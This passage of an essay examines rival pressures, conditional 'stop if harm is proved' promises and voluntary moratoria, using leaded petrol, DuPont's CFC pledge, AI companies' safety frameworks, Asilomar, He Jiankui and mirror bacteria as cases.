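| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the teams are safest when they know least. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When everyone's skill is public, the leader can take full precautions if it is far ahead of the second team, but it cuts them to stay ahead if its lead is small. Hatz reports that Stafford and colleagues, using a later model, also found closely matched competitors particularly dangerous.

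There are exceptions. When both skill and enmity matter little, teams that know everyone's skill can be safer than teams that know only their own. When teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak team taking desperate risks is then less likely to win.

Armstrong and colleagues note, however, that secrecy between rivals can damage the trust they need for an agreement, and an agreement could do more good than keeping them ignorant of each other. Their model assumes that beliefs about rivals are correct. In 1939 the French overestimated the number of laboratories competing with them, and better information might have made them more willing to wait. In 1944 the news from Germany should have removed the need to hurry, as a large lead does in the model, but only Rotblat changed his decision because of it.

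### Would someone else really do it?

The argument that someone else will do it rests on a factual claim, whose effect on the stopping threshold can be calculated. The laboratory director in the earlier example had a threshold of 5%. If there is an 80% chance that a rival would cause the same damage anyway, stopping prevents only a fifth of the expected loss. Her threshold therefore rises to 25%, and she should now continue after two warnings but stop after three.

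But the argument also applies to the benefit. If the benefit is a new vaccine, a rival who ran the experiment would probably produce it too. Stopping then gives up only a fifth of the expected benefit, and the threshold falls back to 5%. The rival raises the threshold only to the extent that the benefit depends on who is first, as it does with a contract, a prize or a military advantage. Joliot's group had little reason to think that the world would go without the neutron figure if they withheld it, but they stood to lose the credit and any money that might come with it.

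A director may also have good reason to go first if she would do the work more safely than her rival. Allied scientists who feared that Hitler would get the bomb first had a strong argument of this kind until they learned that Germany had given up on building one.

The argument is weaker when the rival's decision depends on the researcher's own. George Pegram, who oversaw the Columbia group, decided that secrecy was hopeless after the French refused to keep their results secret, and the Americans then published their papers. Joliot had predicted that others would not hold back, and his own refusal helped make that true. Researchers are most likely to be right about a rival if they have asked what it would do if they stopped.

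Even if a rival is certain to go ahead, a delay can be worthwhile. Suppose the rival would finish a year later, and there is a 30% chance that in that year someone will find a way to prevent the damage. Stopping then avoids 30% of the expected loss, and the director should stop once the probability of danger passes about 17%.

The best historical example is a measurement that Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson made in the spring of 1940. They found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but he complied after Pegram also asked. Later that year German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Nobody in New York could have counted on that mistake. Weart thinks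 that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though this is speculative, since a reactor is still a long way from a bomb.

Secrecy about fission as a whole achieved less. According to Hatz's summary, Katja Grace's study of Szilard judged his success limited or ambiguous at best, though she thought his efforts probably helped later censorship to develop. Delay is most useful when the danger has an end date, as a war does, or when someone uses the time to build a defence. Otherwise, a year's delay may only move the harm to the following year.

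The argument that someone else will do it is an excuse when the person making it would carry on without the rival. One way to find out is to ask what news about the rival would make them stop. Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb, and he left when he learned that it had given up trying. Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason but found other reasons to stay after the German threat disappeared. AI developers who cite their competitors could also say what news would make them stop.

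## Promises to stop if harm is proved

Some developers have publicly promised to stop or restrict their work if specified evidence of danger appears. These conditional promises are a good test of the assumption that people stop once they know a method is unsafe, because the developers have agreed in advance that they should.

In 1925, the makers of leaded petrol promised to stop if their product was proved harmful, and DuPont made a similar promise about CFCs in 1975. Both products turned out to be dangerous. DuPont announced that it would stop 13 years after its promise, and Americans could still buy leaded petrol for their cars in the early 1990s. AI companies have since made more detailed promises and have already begun to rewrite them.

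### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, carmakers knew that higher compression would make engines use less fuel, but it also made them knock. Tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive, and DuPont was the largest manufacturer. Kovarik's *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* describes how refinery workers in New Jersey suddenly went insane after intense exposure to the concentrated additive. Five of them died in October 1924.

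The companies responded to the danger to workers. On the advice of a medical committee, Ethyl withdrew the concentrated fluid that garage staff had been adding to petrol by hand, and in May 1925 the companies suspended all distribution. But safer handling could not keep lead out of the exhaust fumes that everyone in a city breathed.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, was one of those who pressed the government to look into this. In a February 1925 letter, he urged Hugh Cumming, the US Surgeon General, to appoint a commission as soon as possible (Yale University, 1925). Cumming held a conference in Washington on 20 May (U.S. Public Health Service, *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question*, 1925).

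Henderson and a colleague had measured carbon monoxide in streets and garages. Henderson calculated that exhaust from leaded petrol would contain about 1.4 milligrams of lead for every litre of carbon monoxide. A person spending ten hours on a busy street would breathe 4,000 to 5,000 litres of air. About one part in 10,000 of that air was carbon monoxide, so the person would inhale roughly half a milligram of lead. He cited an estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause lead poisoning. His own estimate of the lead inhaled was high because it assumed that every car burned leaded petrol and that no lead stayed in the exhaust system.

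Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that American cars might scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year. He was not certain this would poison anyone, but he thought sales should not resume until somebody had proved that it would not. Alice Hamilton, also of Harvard, had argued in a medical journal that nobody should extend the use of leaded petrol without full information about the hazard.

Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physician whom General Motors had hired the year before, replied that the company cared about facts, not opinions. He said that if anyone showed an actual hazard from handling leaded petrol or from exhaust gases, "the distribution of gasoline with lead in it will be discontinued from that moment".

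This promise partly took the place of a law. Cumming had told the conference that no federal law would let his service control leaded petrol, even if it proved harmful. He added that assurances he had received made him quite certain nobody would need to use police powers against it.

The conference asked Cumming to appoint seven experts and to pay for their investigation entirely from public funds. In January 1926, in *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities Appointed by the Surgeon General*, Howell, Chesney and colleagues (1926) found "no good grounds" for a ban on leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use. They had taken less than eight months to study a poison that builds up in the body over years. Knowing this, they wrote that wider use and longer exposure might still cause chronic disease and that the investigation must not lapse.

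Ethyl did not break Kehoe's promise when it resumed sales in June 1926, because an independent committee had looked for a hazard and had not found one. The problem came afterwards, when the companies that had promised to stop if someone found a danger began paying for nearly all the research that might find it. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes how the Public Health Service declined to fund further studies and took Kehoe's advice that the industry should pay for them. The lead industry built him a laboratory, financed most of his research, and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year from his university. Kehoe wrote that his laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead.

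Kehoe's research rested on a claim about how much lead people normally carry. At the 1925 conference he said that people who had worked with tetraethyl lead excreted no more lead than people who had not. Aub objected that he had tested many ordinary people in the previous three years and found they excreted none. The disagreement mattered because if everybody carries some lead without harm, finding it in a city-dweller's blood is no evidence of danger.

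The geochemist Clair Patterson reopened the question in 1965. He estimated how much lead people and air would have contained without industry, whereas Kehoe had compared exposed people with other exposed people. Patterson concluded that Americans had at least 100 times the natural amount of lead in their blood, and that the air in their cities had about 2,000 times the natural amount. He also argued that lead could do damage well below the level at which doctors recognised poisoning.

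By the early 1970s American cars were burning more than 270,000 tons of lead a year in petrol. In 1991 Carl Hutter, who managed DuPont's lead additives, was still defending their export. He told the Multinational Monitor (1991), a magazine critical of large companies, that DuPont would not export them "if we felt that this was a hazard to people." The United States did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

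Nriagu writes that Kehoe knew his assurance was worthless. The proceedings don't show whether he did, and he may well have meant it. Even so, his employers could have gone on selling leaded petrol for just as long, because he demanded proof of harm and they controlled the research.

### DuPont's pledge on CFCs

In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, because a single chlorine atom from them can destroy large numbers of ozone molecules. DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, called the idea speculative. On 30 June 1975 it advertised in the *New York Times* that it was prepared to stop production "should reputable evidence show that some fluorocarbons cause a health hazard". *Du Pont*, a hostile case study of the company, notes that a trade magazine soon afterwards quoted DuPont's chairman calling the theory "a science fiction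 tale".

The pledge came in several versions. Smith (1998) quotes a firmer one from testimony to Congress, in which DuPont "will stop production" if credible data show that CFCs cannot be used without a threat to health. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives a version in which the threat has to be "significant". None of the quoted versions defines reputable or credible evidence, or specifies who would decide when it had been found.

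The first test of DuPont's promise came in September 1976. According to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*, the National Academy of Sciences upheld Molina and Rowland's theory that month but advised the government to postpone regulation. DuPont did not stop making CFCs, though some of its customers had already stopped using them. Johnson Wax gave up CFCs in its spray cans in June 1975, other companies followed, and by 1978 the government had banned most aerosol uses. In 1980 DuPont helped to set up an industry alliance to oppose wider restrictions.

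In the early 1980s DuPont had a fair case for waiting. The Academy lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% to between 2% and 4%. The company had also been spending about $1 million a year on atmospheric science, and it did not control the field as Kehoe's sponsors controlled research on lead. But the industry also worked behind the scenes to discourage federal funding for ozone research likely to find fault with CFCs, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

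The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 revived the issue. The next summer two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. In September 1986 DuPont said that it still saw no immediate hazard from current emissions, but that limiting them worldwide would be prudent. It later supported the Montreal Protocol, the September 1987 treaty that required countries to halve CFC production by the end of the century.

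On 22 February 1988, three senators wrote to DuPont, urging it to honour its pledge and stop making CFCs. Richard Heckert, by then the chairman, replied on 4 March, repeating the pledge but saying that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March, the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists that NASA had assembled, reported that the ozone layer had thinned by 2.3% between 1969 and 1986. On 24 March, DuPont said it would phase out CFCs completely. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* noted that the company gave no date.

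McFarland, a DuPont scientist, was the panel's only member from industry. He presumably knew much of the evidence when Heckert wrote that it did not justify large cuts, although the panel may have kept its findings confidential until publication.

### Why DuPont changed its mind

Heckert said that DuPont acted as soon as hard evidence appeared. The dates support him. Earlier forecasts of ozone loss had come from computer models, whereas the panel reported losses that had already happened, over the populated north as well as Antarctica. Aircraft measurements in 1987 had also linked the Antarctic hole to chlorine.

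But DuPont had changed direction in 1986, when scientists still disagreed about what caused the ozone hole. Steed and the alliance's director believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont preferred a treaty because it would also bind its European rivals. US manufacturers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the American aerosol ban, while European companies went on selling CFCs for spray cans.

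Stopping also cost DuPont unusually little. CFCs brought in about 2% of its sales, and their price had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the company's conduct to the prospect of this new market, the political effect of the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effect in the week of the 1988 decision. That may be true, because managers had worked out the commercial case two years earlier.

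DuPont spent nothing on CFC substitutes in the early 1980s, and according to Smith its research spending on them reached the company's normal level only after countries had signed the treaty. In 1986 DuPont said substitutes were about five years away, if someone provided the incentives. This record contradicts the account some people have given, that DuPont had a replacement ready and wanted to force its customers to buy it. European producers suspected a technical breakthrough in 1986. Expiring patents don't explain the change either, since the patents on CFCs had run out in the 1940s.

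As Pielke points out in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, substitutes made regulation easier to accept throughout the ozone story, and regulation created a market for them. The evidence probably determined when DuPont announced the phase-out, but without the treaty and the prospect of a profitable replacement, the same evidence would have met much more resistance. The effects of the evidence, the treaty and the replacement are hard to separate any further because DuPont faced all three at once.

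DuPont also phased out CFCs more slowly than a promise to stop production suggests. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFCs by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to a quotation collected by the Cry Wolf Project. A year later, with its own substitutes further along, it was urging the government to move faster, but it was still making CFCs in 1995. Smith treats this as a failure to keep the pledge. DuPont answered that the US government had asked it to continue and that people still needed CFCs for existing equipment. Some delay was reasonable for equipment such as hospital refrigerators, but DuPont had not mentioned delay in its pledge.

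### AI safety frameworks

Frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, have made more precise promises. In a safety framework, a company sets a capability threshold in advance, which is an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. If tests show that a model has this ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. These may include protection against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous requests. If the safeguards are not ready, the company is supposed to wait or halt.

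A promise to stop at a capability threshold improves on Kehoe's promise because a model can cross the threshold before it has hurt anyone. Kehoe asked for proof of harm, which with a slow poison arrives only after many people have absorbed it.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 because of competition, since a company that pauses alone slows itself down but not its rivals. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer (in "The end of voluntary pauses") reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

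Anthropic's reasoning is that someone else will do it anyway, and this argument has the same strengths and weaknesses here as it had for physicists. The exception also probably applies most of the time. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote later in the year that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, the company would seldom have to pause. If every developer adopts the same exception, none of them has to stop.

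The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

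On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had paused some training in August, and it began releasing the model on 3 September. The public version refused advanced requests about hacking, and only a small group of testers had access to the full abilities. OpenAI's framework does not forbid release at the Critical level if the safeguards are good enough, so this was not obviously a breach. But OpenAI wrote the standard, tested the model and decided that the safeguards met it, all while it had a product ready to release.

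Amodei made a much broader promise on 30 November 2026, in an essay that also announced a six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model. He wrote that he thought it possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes the whole sentence, which begins by calling a stop or a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first.

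That reason would presumably still apply if Amodei lost his faith in safe development, and he does not explain in that sentence why Anthropic would stop anyway. Like Hutter's promise about lead exports, this one depends on what the company believes, so no test result could show outsiders that the condition had been met. But in the same essay, Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for rules that would block the training or deployment of models above certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. DuPont had similarly asked for an international agreement before it agreed to give up CFCs.

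### The terms that matter

Whether a conditional promise binds anyone depends mostly on five terms. The people who made these promises left most of those terms unspecified or kept the power to decide them.

| Term | Leaded petrol, 1925 | DuPont, 1975 | Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the proof | Nobody named | Nobody named | The company |
| What standard applies | An "actual hazard" | "Reputable evidence" of a health hazard | Capability thresholds at OpenAI; in Amodei's promise, the company's own belief |
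| Who pays for the tests | The public until 1926, then mainly industry | Industry and governments | Mainly the company |
| Who can rewrite the promise | The company | The company | The company |
| What a breach costs | Very little | Embarrassment in Congress | Mainly reputation, apart from any legal penalty |

Even an honest company's promise to stop can mean almost nothing if it requires too much proof. The laboratory director in the earlier example should stop once the probability of danger passes 5%, which takes two independent warnings. Suppose she has promised to stop only when the danger is proved, and counts 95% as proof. Four warnings raise the probability to 72% and five to 91%, so she carries on without breaking her promise. She stops only after the sixth, when the probability reaches 98%. Kehoe's promise likewise sounded like a commitment to safety but required far more evidence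 than the stopping threshold does.

M. DeM. Touart, the medical director of a New York hospital, proposed the opposite rule at the 1925 conference. He said that leaded petrol was under suspicion and that companies should withhold it until someone conclusively showed that it was not poisonous. Licensing works roughly this way, because the developer must show that a product is safe before selling it. Touart's version was too strict, since nobody can prove conclusively that a substance is harmless. J. F. Cole made that objection in 1975 when he defended lead in petrol. The same objection applies to demanding conclusive proof of harm, but Cole was content to leave that burden on the critics.

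Funding affects how soon harm can be proved, so a company's promise to act on evidence is stronger when others can afford to collect that evidence. The 1925 conference insisted on public funds for the committee of seven, but not for the longer studies that the committee said were essential. With CFCs, by contrast, British scientists found the ozone hole, and a panel assembled by NASA measured the wider losses.

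A company seldom needs to rewrite a vague promise. DuPont's 1975 pledge did not say how much evidence was enough, so the company could repeat it word for word in 1988 while refusing to do what the senators asked. Anthropic's pledge to pause was specific enough to restrict the company, so Anthropic had to remove it, and everyone could see the change. Critics were right to complain, but they could do so only because the pledge was definite. A promise would be harder to escape if an outside body had to agree before anyone could weaken it, but neither company's framework gives an outsider that power.

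It is less clear how much breaking such a promise harms a company. The senators' letter embarrassed DuPont because the company prided itself on its reputation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. The pledge was printed in a newspaper, so three senators could quote it 13 years later, and that probably made it harder for DuPont to dismiss the panel's report. Embarrassment alone was not enough, since Heckert's first answer to the letter was no. If the panel had reported a year later, DuPont would probably have kept repeating its pledge and making CFCs until then.

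## Voluntary moratoria and professional norms

The makers of leaded petrol and CFCs promised to stop once someone proved harm. Scientists have sometimes agreed to stop much earlier, through a moratorium, which halts a kind of work for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Such an agreement is usually not legally binding, so it lasts only as long as each scientist chooses to comply.

Molecular biologists agreed in 1974 to put off certain experiments, and apparently all of them did. In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies, although several scientists had told him not to make any. Since December 2024 a group of prominent biologists has asked that nobody build "mirror" bacteria, which cannot yet be made.

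### The Berg letter

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg was joining DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. Some of it came from a virus that carries tumour genes. Robert Pollack, a colleague at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, worried that it might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium used constantly in laboratories and also found in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put it into bacteria, but he stopped because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives this account. Pollack had the advantage of warning the one person who could halt the work, who was also among those at risk.

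Other researchers moved quickly. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where they worked. Scientists at a conference that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the dangers, and the Academy turned to Berg. On 26 July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

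1. Giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or a new ability to make toxins.
2. Joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as the small rings of DNA that bacteria carry.

For a third type of experiment, putting animal DNA into bacteria, they asked only for careful thought. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", which was far weaker evidence than Robert Kehoe or DuPont had demanded.

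Cohen and Boyer were among the 11 people who signed the 1974 letter calling for a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, and the letter's first example of the new technique was their own work. They could have done the experiments they were asking others to give up. The request was also small, since most research could continue and the meeting to discuss the risks was only months away.

Many scientists protested the moratorium, but according to the National Library of Medicine everyone observed it. Nobody inspected laboratories, so that claim can only mean that no breach came to light. But a secret experiment would have been of limited use to an ambitious biologist, because publishing it would have revealed the breach.

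### Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with some lawyers and 16 journalists. After four days they agreed, though not unanimously, that recombinant DNA research should go ahead under strict guidelines, which NIH issued in July 1976.

The guidelines matched precautions to risk on two scales. Physical containment ran from P1, standard laboratory practice, through P3, where the whole laboratory was under negative air pressure, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Biological containment depended on weakening the bacteria. The lowest level, EK1, used an ordinary laboratory strain that was unlikely to settle in the human bowel. At EK2, researchers had to alter the strain so that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, they also had to test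 the bacteria by feeding them to animals.

The NIH guidelines made restraint easier because a biologist with a risky experiment could do it in a more secure laboratory or with weakened bacteria, instead of having to abandon it or defy colleagues. The guidelines could also be amended, and researchers who expect evidence to loosen a rule have less reason to break it. Experience soon suggested that the dangers were minimal, and NIH began to relax the rules in 1978.

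Some researchers broke the rules anyway. In 1977, when several laboratories were racing to produce insulin, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a ring of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They said they had destroyed the clones and repeated the work with approved material. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two women in Italy and Israel without his university's approval, and later faced sanctions. The Associated Press's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018) describes his case as a precedent for He Jiankui's.

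Both breaches came after the period of purely voluntary restraint, which lasted less than two years. NIH funded the great majority of recombinant DNA research and could withhold its money, so researchers had a financial as well as a professional reason to follow the 1976 guidelines.

Critics have objected more to what the Asilomar meeting left out than to its rules. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda to concentrate on laboratory accidents. That probably helped a large group agree in four days, but containment levels offer no protection against someone who means to release a microbe.

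The public was also left out. The historian Benjamin Hurlbut questions why people still see small groups led by scientists as the best way to decide about new technologies. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a halt to the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied them. The panel let the work proceed with some extra safeguards, and the city passed an ordinance in 1977, which the National Library of Medicine overlooks when it says that none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s became law. The residents did not behave as scientists afraid of public control might have expected, though other communities might have decided differently.

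### He Jiankui and the people he told

CRISPR, first described in 2012, is a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. Using it on a patient's blood cells changes only that patient, but a child born from an edited embryo can pass the change on to later generations. Most scientists thought nobody should try editing embryos in this way yet.

At a small meeting in California in January 2017, He Jiankui, of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, told leading researchers that making gene-edited humans before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later he applied to a hospital ethics committee for permission to do so. Cohen (2019) reconstructed the events that followed in *The untold story of the 'circle of trust' behind the world's first gene-edited babies*.

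The plan was to disable a gene called CCR5, which HIV uses to infect cells, in the embryos of couples in which the man had HIV. The first couples came to discuss consent in June 2017. After one failed attempt, a woman was pregnant by April 2018, and twin girls were born that October. The news broke on 26 November, when a reporter found the project in an online clinical trial registry.

Ryan Ferrell, who handled He Jiankui's publicity, listed about 60 people outside the study who by then knew about the plan or suspected it. Several had objected.

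| Person | Connection | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Quake | Former supervisor at Stanford | Says he discouraged the idea, then urged proper ethical approval |
| Bill Efcavitch | Adviser to He Jiankui's sequencing company | Asked why he would take such a risk with his career |
| Steve Lombardi | Business consultant | Told him to deal with the ethics, while looking for investors |
| William Hurlbut | Stanford bioethicist | Spent many hours with him and admonished him |
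| Matthew Porteus | Stanford doctor and CRISPR researcher | Spent half an hour or more explaining why it was wrong |
| Mark DeWitt | Berkeley biophysicist | Says he tried to dissuade him |
| Craig Mello | Nobel laureate and adviser to the company | Wrote, after learning of the pregnancy, that it met no real medical need and put the child at risk |

Some of these warnings were weaker than they may appear. Quake told the Associated Press that his advice had been "very broad", and when he heard about the pregnancy he called it "quite an achievement". Mello asked He Jiankui not to keep him informed. Porteus was blunt, but he met with He Jiankui in early 2018, after the first attempt at a pregnancy, and did not know that the trial had started.

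At least one scientist helped He Jiankui. Michael Deem, his doctoral supervisor at Rice University, told the Associated Press that he had worked with He on the embryo-editing project and had been present when some participants gave consent. Deem's lawyers later said that he had not met the parents of any edited embryo. In *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, Williams notes a report that Deem regularly received data from the trial, which Deem also denies.

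Porteus gave the most useful account of why the objectors went no further. When he heard nothing more, he assumed that He Jiankui had dropped the idea, and he also felt bound by confidentiality. In Xconomy's *JK Told Me He Was Planning This* (2018), Porteus defended the principle that scientists should be able to trust each other with unfinished plans, but thought he could have asked a senior colleague for advice without giving a name. Yu Jun, a genome scientist who sat in on the June 2017 consent meeting, told Cohen that he had not known about any plan to implant edited embryos and that what happened in the room was none of his business.

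Even someone who wanted to report the plan would have had trouble deciding whom to tell. No international body enforced rules on embryo editing, and Chinese guidelines prohibited embryo research that violated "ethical or moral principles" without specifying those principles. The hospital had apparently approved the trial, but it later said that its committee had never met to discuss it and that the signatures on the approval form might be forgeries.

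### Guidance that looked like permission

In early 2017, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were "necessarily vague". He Jiankui's ethics application that March cited an Academies report as justification, according to GEN's *CRISPR's China Crisis*. The day news of his gene-edited babies broke, the bioethicist Alta Charo asked him over dinner whether he understood the importance of the Academies' principles and similar British ones. He Jiankui replied that he had complied with all of them.

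Benjamin Hurlbut, William Hurlbut's son, thinks the committee helped cause He Jiankui's experiment by failing to draw a clear line. Richard Hynes, a committee member, replies that nothing in the report permitted the experiment.

Hynes is right about the text. The trial already used sperm washing to keep the fathers from passing on HIV, so the children had no medical need that could justify the risk of the edit. Porteus, who had helped write the report, told He Jiankui in person that the project was unjustified, so it is hard to attribute the later attempts to a misunderstanding.

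Charo doubts that even a moratorium would have stopped him. She may well be right, particularly if he forged documents, as Chinese investigators said. But a clear ban might have changed what the other 60 people did. If Porteus had spoken up, he would have been reporting a breach rather than betraying a colleague's confidence about a bad idea, and investors would have had less reason to meet with him.

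The history of medicine also gave He Jiankui a reason to expect forgiveness. Scientists denounced Robert Edwards when he announced the first "test-tube baby" in 1978, but he later won a Nobel Prize for the work. He Jiankui's ethics application compared the planned experiment to Edwards's prize-winning work. A profession weakens its warnings when it later honours some of the people it condemned for going first.

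### After the trial

In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China then amended its criminal code, and since March 2021 implanting a gene-edited human embryo has been a crime in serious cases. Anyone who repeats the experiment there now risks prison as well as disgrace, and colleagues who hear of a plan can report it to the authorities.

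Scientists can avoid a national ban on heritable editing by working in another country. He Jiankui had discussed basing a company for "genetic medical tourism" in China or Thailand, where he thought the rules might be looser. In May 2025 professional and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. By the end of that year two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, had announced that they would work towards heritable editing, and Preventive had raised about $30 million. Both said that laboratory research would come first, and neither had used edited embryos to start a pregnancy, as He Jiankui did. Because the companies are privately funded, they are less exposed to the penalties that universities and public funders can usually impose on a scientist, such as withdrawing a job or a grant.

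### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. Chemists can already make mirror versions of some of these molecules, which are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of such molecules.

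In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues warned that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. They argued that the immune systems of people, animals and plants recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and might fail to react to reversed ones. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many predators might be unable to digest it. It could then spread like an invasive species and cause lethal infections in many kinds of plants and animals.

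The group that warned against creating mirror bacteria included people who had held this as a long-term goal, and most of the group began as sceptics. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. These people had the most to lose from the warning, so their change of mind makes it more credible. But the group thought the capability was at least a decade away, so those who gave up the goal did not have to abandon an experiment that was about to succeed.

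Scientists who warned about the risks of mirror bacteria asked funders to refuse work aimed at creating them. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They opposed new restrictions on making mirror molecules for other purposes, such as drugs.

Critics doubt several steps in the argument. British government science advisers have said that reversed molecules might hinder a bacterium's attack as well as the body's defence, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, an article on the Kazakh news site KZ24. Adamala and colleagues expected that a mirror bacterium might not need any special means of attack. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a properly functioning immune system clears them.

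Food is another possible limit, because many natural nutrients would have the wrong handedness. This would be a disadvantage, but *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and a mirror version should be able to do the same. Genetic engineers could also enable it to consume ordinary glucose.

The hardest objection to answer is that the warnings about mirror life are all extrapolation. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary that supports a ban, concedes that confirming some of the risks would require creating the organism. Researchers can still test parts of the argument safely, and experiments have already found that mirror proteins resist the cutting that immune cells need to do, and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Whether a whole bacterium would spread in the wild is much less certain.

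The World Health Organization, in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), sees few benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity, because chemists could make enough mirror molecules without it. If the benefit is that small and the possible loss is most complex life, even a very low probability of that loss justifies not creating a mirror organism.

That argument is weaker for earlier steps towards a mirror bacterium. Some scientists would also rule out making a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that assembles proteins in a cell, because it would be an important step towards the organism. But a mirror ribosome could also make useful mirror proteins, so giving it up would mean losing more to avert a less direct danger. Researchers who agree that nobody should make a mirror bacterium still disagree about which earlier steps to rule out.

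### What funders and international bodies decided

By late 2026 several bodies had acted on the warning, but none had imposed a worldwide ban. ECOticias reports that the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, two private American funders, said they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks "extraordinarily high" and proposed a forum to develop rules.

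The United States went furthest with its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, which prohibits federal funding for several kinds of research. One of these is creating mirror organisms, according to Clemson University's summary. Violators can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for five years, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Officials scheduled the policy to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). The policy does not cover research that companies fund themselves.

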